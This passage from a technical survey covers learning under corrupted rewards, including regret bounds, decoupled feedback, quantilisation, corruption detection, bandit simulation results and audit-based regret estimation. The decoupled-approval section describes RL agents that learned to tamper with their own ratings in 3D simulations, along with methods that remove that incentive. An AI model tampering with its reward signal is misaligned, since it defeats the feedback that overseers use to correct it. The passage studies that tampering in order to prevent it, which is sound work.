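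Instead, they assume that at most q states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the learner can reach every state and stay wherever it likes, and many states have high rewards. Even then, two idealised learners can have nearly the worst possible regret: one that maximises observed reward, and one that uses Bayesian reasoning to maximise expected true reward, treating observed rewards only as evidence.

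Both learners eventually settle on a favourite state. In some environment with the same observed rewards, that state has the lowest true reward and another state has a true reward of 1. Two corrupt states are enough for this. When 100 states might be corrupt, the regret approaches 0.99 per step. This answers the objection much better than the first theorem does, because assuming two corrupt states is not absurd.

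The corrupt state still has to be the one the learner prefers. That would be unlikely if faults struck at random, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it happens in their examples, where the fault itself makes the state attractive. The result also concerns the worst environment in the class. By definition, the Bayesian learner has the lowest possible regret averaged over its own prior, so a designer with good information about likely faults has less reason to worry.

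### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner can only find out a state's reward by visiting it. If the shower breaks the sensor, every reading of the shower's reward comes from a broken sensor. In what Everitt and colleagues call **decoupled** feedback, the learner receives information about one state's reward while in another. The robot might stand in the kitchen and ask a person whether showering is useful.

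They assume that at most q states distort the information the learner receives there. The learner can then work out all true rewards in finite time if, for every state, one of these conditions holds:

- it can learn about the state from at least one place known to be safe, or
- it can learn about the state from more than 2q places.

In the second case, the learner takes a majority vote. With q = 2, at most two of five reports are false, so at least three agree on the true reward. Once the learner knows the true rewards, its average regret per step falls towards zero. The verified rewards of Rangi and colleagues play the same role as reports from a safe place.

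The theorem shows that learning is possible but does not show that it is fast. Its proof uses a random walk, and the time limit is over 300 billion steps for 25 states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states.

The assumption fits faulty sensors better than faulty judges. A person who overrates showering will do so in both the kitchen and the garden, so a majority vote confirms the mistake. Watching a person act may also not be enough, because their actions mostly provide information about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues think that stories about many situations, or careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory, are more likely to meet the conditions.

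*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to actions. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one, asks a person to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The person has to consider long-term consequences, because the learner simply favours the highest-rated actions.

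Suppose one action presses a button that adds 10 to the next rating the learner receives, and the learner presses it half the time. If the learner is rated on the action it carried out, pressing always earns the extra 10, so the learner presses more often. If the action to carry out and the action to be rated are drawn separately, the extra 10 is added to half the ratings of pressing and half the ratings of not pressing. Both ratings rise by 5 on average, so the difference between them stays the same.

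This works for a bonus of any size, though larger bonuses make individual updates noisier. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as without corruption, but this result does not bound regret. They assume that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action, so the method would fail if a button raised only the rating for pressing it. In their experiments in a 3D simulation, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled versions avoided tampering and still did their task well.

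### Choosing at random among states that look good

Quantilisation needs no extra feedback. The learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Even if a corrupt state has the highest observed reward, it is no more likely to be picked than any other state on the list.

If at most q of S states are corrupt and at least a share 1 − δ of states have rewards of δ or more, the best choice of δ gives an average regret per step of at most

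1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

With 1,000 states, one of them corrupt, δ is about 0.97 and the list contains about 32 states. The regret bound is about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for the two idealised learners. Regret is still linear, at up to 62,000 over a million steps. The bound applies to the average regret over the learner's random choice of state, and a learner that picks the corrupt state stays there for the whole run.

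Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was truly worth 0, one or more goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises observed reward. The results below are averages over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Goal tiles | Learner | Observed reward per step | True reward per step |
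|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 1 | Quantilisation, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 1 | Quantilisation, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Quantilisation, δ = 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 4 | Quantilisation, δ = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, the two methods earn the same observed reward, but quantilisation earns over 70 times as much true reward. Four of the five tiles on its list are good, so one would expect a true reward of about 0.72, and the results are close to that.

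With one goal tile, both thresholds should select the same two tiles and give a true reward of about 0.45, but the higher threshold gave only 0.05. The difference is too large to be chance, so the program probably did something the simple definition leaves out.

The method depends on good states outnumbering corrupt ones and on the learner being able to stay in a good state. Everitt and colleagues give a general version for learners that must keep moving, but its guarantee can be very weak, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

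### Spotting false rewards by their neighbours

A designer may also know that similar states have similar true rewards. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than a known distance between the states, and that corrupt states violate this limit more than any other states do. In one of their grids, neighbouring true rewards differ by at most 1, so a reading of 11 next to readings of 6 and 7 stands out.

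The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule, then marks them as corrupt one at a time, worst first, until the remaining states are consistent with each other. It replaces each marked state's observed reward with the lowest reward consistent with the remaining states. If some truly optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, a policy that is optimal for the repaired rewards is also optimal for the true ones, and so has no regret.

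In that grid, a standard learning algorithm reached an observed reward of 73 per episode but a true reward of only 48. With the detection step, it reached the best possible true reward of 64, though it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes as a learner that received the true rewards. It did equally well in a second grid where the best route passed through corrupt states, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

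The method of Mancuso and colleagues needs a distance between states that suits the true rewards. If the distance lets rewards differ too much between states, the algorithm misses false rewards, and if it lets them differ too little, the algorithm marks uncorrupted states as corrupt. Corruption that rises gradually towards a false peak would also escape detection, because no observed reward would differ sharply from those of nearby states.

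## Measuring true regret in simulations and in use

True regret is easy to calculate in a simulation because the programmer chooses the true rewards. In use, those rewards are usually hidden, so a designer has to estimate true regret by checking a random sample of rounds.

### What to record in a simulation

The program should store the true and observed reward of every arm in every round, along with the arm the learner played. For nine arms and 100,000 rounds, that is 1.8 million rewards, or about 15 megabytes. Logging only the played arms' rewards isn't enough, because observed regret and C also depend on the other arms' rewards.

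1. Calculate true regret from the arms' known means and observed regret from the stored observed rewards. Plot both against the round number.
2. Calculate both C and the pulled-arm corruption, and say which of them any plot or table uses.
3. Vary C, starting from zero, and vary the timing of the attack.
4. Give every algorithm the same true rewards, and number the arms at random. Some algorithms break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered arm, which helps them if the best arm happens to come first.
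5. Show the spread between runs as well as the average.

The 2C inequality can be used to check the program. In every run, regret against the truly best arm should change by at most 2C when the drawn true rewards replace the observed ones. A larger change means the program has an error, and a likely one is that it counts C only on the arms played.

The order of moves within each round also matters. Wang and colleagues point out that many robust algorithms rely on choosing arms at random, which doesn't protect them against a strong adversary, one who acts after seeing the chosen arm. A simulation in which the adversary moves first therefore provides no evidence about how an algorithm performs against a strong adversary. To simulate a strong adversary, the program should also compute what the adversary would have done to each of the other arms, because C and observed regret are otherwise undefined.

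### Signs of a mistaken measure

A flat regret curve usually means that the learner has found the best arm. On observed rewards, it can also mean that the learner is stuck on a bad one. Take the earlier example in which arm A always gives 0.7, arm B always gives 0.5, and the adversary shows A's reward as 0.2 for the first 500 rounds. If the run continues to round 2,000, a learner that always plays B has these regrets:

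| Round | Observed regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| 1,250 | 0 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 150 | 400 |

The observed regret curve stays at zero for 750 rounds after the attack ends, because A's total observed reward takes that long to catch up with B's. A simulation that stopped at round 1,000 would make always playing B look optimal. A plot of how often the learner plays each arm would show the problem immediately.

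True regret calculated from means can't be negative, so a curve that falls well below zero must have been calculated from other rewards. The learner really gained only if the corruption changed the payoff itself, not just the reported reward.

A third sign is that the algorithms rank differently under the two regrets, as the learners that always played A or B did. Anyone comparing algorithms should calculate both regrets for all of them, especially when their published bounds use different definitions of regret.

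### SAMBA against four other algorithms

*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* defines regret using the arms' true means and applies that definition to every algorithm it tests. The main simulation runs for 100,000 rounds with nine arms, whose means range from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and corruption levels up to 5,000. The attack follows one of four schedules: consecutive rounds from the start, every second round from the start, consecutive rounds from round 25,000, or rounds chosen at random from the first 10,000.

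SAMBA had the lowest regret in most of these settings, and its lead shrank as C grew. At C = 2,000, the attack from round 25,000 made BARBAR's regret rise suddenly but had little effect on SAMBA's.

A second simulation varies the number of arms, with mean rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The attack again starts at round 25,000, with C = 3,000. The table shows average true regret.

| Arms | SAMBA | Fast-Slow | BARBAR | CBARBAR | OMD |
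|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 630 | 1,474 | 2,011 | 4,189 | 2,038 |
| 8 | 884 | 2,265 | 8,814 | 6,901 | 2,840 |
| 10 | 1,055 | 3,520 | 3,599 | 6,285 | 3,323 |
| 15 | 1,723 | 7,956 | 4,801 | 11,874 | 4,576 |
| 20 | 2,947 | 10,269 | 8,675 | 12,668 | 8,460 |
| 30 | 3,534 | 12,661 | 10,696 | 14,644 | 10,189 |

Fast-Slow is a two-speed version of the algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues and requires C as an input. CBARBAR is a later variant of BARBAR. Like Tsallis-INF, OMD solves an optimisation problem in every round. For comparison, choosing among 30 arms at random would give a regret of nearly 50,000.

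SAMBA's regret was less than half that of any other algorithm in every row. The other columns show that a worst-case bound can reveal little about a particular test. CBARBAR had higher regret than BARBAR with every number of arms except eight, even though its bound has a corruption term of C and BARBAR's has KC. BARBAR's regret with eight arms was also more than twice its regret with ten. The arms' mean rewards or a few bad runs might explain this, but a reader can't tell because the table reports only averages.

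These attacks are also much weaker than the worst case. An adversary with C = 3,000 could force a regret of about 3,000 on any learner by making the best two arms look equally good, as in the earlier lower bound. SAMBA's regret of 630 with six arms is about a fifth of that. The simulated attacks follow a fixed schedule, whereas the adversary in the theory can react to everything the learner has done.

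C is hard to interpret because the description of the simulation gives the timing of the attack but not the altered rewards. By the paper's formal definition, each round can add at most 0.9 to C with these nine arms, so a C of 5,000 needs at least 5,556 attacked rounds. If the program instead counted each attacked round as 1, C under the formal definition would be at most 4,500.

The other detail is SAMBA's step size of 0.05. With nine arms, this is below the theorem's limit of 0.125. With 30 evenly spaced arms, the limit falls to about 0.035. If the step size stayed the same, the theorem doesn't cover SAMBA's good result there, so the result doesn't test the theorem, though it still counts in favour of the algorithm in practice.

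In the simulations, one run took 2.3 seconds with SAMBA, 0.7 seconds with BARBAR and about 29 minutes with OMD. The other algorithms ran 100 times in each setting of the main simulation, but OMD was too slow for that, so its averages are less certain.

### BARBAT with shared data and extra feedback

Hu and Chen test three extensions of BARBAT in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, the conference version of their paper on the algorithm. They also define regret using the arms' true mean rewards. Each test has 12 or 16 arms, and they average the results over 50 runs. The plots for the first two tests cover 50,000 rounds, with C = 2,000 or 5,000.

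| Test | Algorithms compared with BARBAT |
|---|---|
| Ten learners share their data | DRAA, which also shares data; BARBAR and an FTRL algorithm, with each learner working alone |
| Playing one arm also reveals the rewards of some others | Two FTRL algorithms |
| The learner plays three of 12 arms, or four of 16, in each round | HYBRID and three versions of LBINF |

FTRL, the follow-the-regularised-leader method, includes Tsallis-INF. BARBAT had the lowest regret in all three tests. With ten learners, its regret per learner also rose the least when C went from 2,000 to 5,000. Hu and Chen plot these results as curves. The regret axis reaches about 4,000 per learner in the first test. In the second, it reaches 4,000 or 5,000 at the lower corruption level and 10,000 at the higher one.

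The first test's most useful comparison is between BARBAT and DRAA, because both share data among learners. BARBAT's lead over BARBAR comes from both having ten times as much data and using fixed epochs. None of the three tests compares BARBAT with BARBAR using a single learner and ordinary feedback, so they don't show how much BARBAT gains in practice from removing the factor K.

The corruption may also be lighter than a C of 5,000 over 50,000 rounds suggests. In the proof in Hu and Chen's first version, C is the total corruption over all learners. Counted that way, 5,000 is 1% of the 500,000 rewards that the ten learners receive, or an average of 500 per learner. If C applied to each learner separately, up to 10% of the data could be false.

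With 12 arms, the constants in the first version's formulas give a single learner a first epoch of about 48,600 rounds, in which it plays every arm equally often. With 16 arms, the first epoch lasts about 67,600 rounds, so a run of 50,000 would end before the algorithm had used any of its data. The version for the second test has the same epoch lengths and gives the spare rounds of the first epoch to the lowest-numbered arm. The program for that test probably used smaller constants. If so, the curves describe a tuned algorithm that the proof doesn't cover exactly. Papers that publish simulations should report such changes to the constants, which can matter more than the difference between two bounds.

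Simulations like these can catch programming errors and compare algorithms at problem sizes where the proven bounds are too loose to help. They can't confirm a guarantee against every adversary, because each simulation covers only a few attacks on a few sets of arms. They also don't show how often real fraudsters attack or whether real rewards have fixed means.

### Estimating true regret from random audits

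Audits can measure how well any learner is doing, as well as provide rewards for algorithms to learn from. For example, a platform might phone a diner to confirm her rating, or send a technician to read a thermometer.

Suppose a designer audits n of the learner's rounds, chosen at random. The average of the n true rewards estimates the learner's mean true reward over the whole run. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of the average is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.025 for 400 audits.

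Regret also requires the comparator's mean. With another 400 independent audits of the comparator, the standard error of the difference is at most

√(0.025² + 0.025²) ≈ 0.035.

For example, suppose the audits give average rewards of 0.62 for the learner and 0.71 for the comparator over 100,000 rounds. The estimated regret is 0.09 per round, or 9,000 in total. If the standard error is 0.035 per round, a 95% interval of about two standard errors each way runs from roughly 2,000 to 16,000. That is enough to show that the learner earns less than the comparator, but too wide to compare two good algorithms. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 5,000 audits on each side.

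The designer can often estimate regret more precisely by using the log of which arms the learner played. Regret arises only in rounds where the learner and the comparator choose different arms. If they differ in 10% of rounds, the designer can audit 400 of those rounds and randomly switch another 400 to the comparator's arm. The standard error of regret per round then falls to about 0.0035, or 350 over the whole run.

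The estimate depends on several conditions:

- **Random selection.** Auditing only suspicious or convenient rounds gives the average for those rounds. Missing answers cause a similar problem. If 10% of the diners don't answer the phone, their ratings could move the true average by up to 0.1, four times the standard error.
- **Audits that the attacker can't foresee.** If a platform always audits on Mondays, an attacker can stop on Saturday so that the learner is back on the best arm by Monday. The audited rewards would all be correct, but they wouldn't represent the rest of the week.
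- **A sample of the comparator's true rewards.** The designer has to play the comparator in randomly chosen rounds, because nobody can audit a meal that no one ate. Rounds in which the learner chose the comparator by itself are a cheaper substitute, but they can mislead if the true means change over time and the learner chose it mostly on good days.

Checking only for false readings can miss an attack that this comparison would reveal. In the earlier attack on two arms with losses of 0.2 and 0.5, the attacker falsified at most 0.2% of a million readings, so a random sample of 400 rounds would contain no false reading at least 45% of the time. The learner's mean true loss in the same sample would be about 0.5, while an audit of the better arm would show 0.2.

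Audits of the learner's rounds can estimate the pulled-arm corruption by multiplying the average difference between true and observed rewards by the number of rounds, but they can't estimate C.

### Choosing the comparator

In practice, the designer doesn't know which arm is truly best. Using the arm with the highest average in the log as the comparator can hide regret, because the attack that misled the learner may have distorted the same log. Suppose restaurant B has the higher average in the log, although A's true mean is 0.7 and B's is 0.5. If the learner always recommends B, it and the comparator both have a mean true reward of 0.5. The audits then give an estimated regret of about zero, although the learner is losing 0.2 per round. More audits would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

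Using the wrong comparator can only underestimate the true regret, because regret against any comparator is at most the true regret. A clearly positive estimate therefore shows a real loss even if the comparator is wrong, but an estimate of zero is reassuring only if the designer chose the comparator from trustworthy data.

A designer can avoid the corrupted log by choosing the arm with the highest audited average, but using the same audits to estimate that arm's mean creates the opposite error. The highest average is partly due to luck, as in the earlier coin example. With ten arms that each have a true mean of 0.5 and 400 audits of each, the highest average will be about 0.538, so every learner appears to lose 0.038 per round, or 3,800 over 100,000 rounds.

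Choosing the comparator with one set of audits and measuring it with a new set fixes this. The arm chosen may still be the wrong one, but it is usually nearly as good as the best. With 400 audits per arm, an arm 0.1 worse than the best comes out ahead of it about 0.2% of the time.
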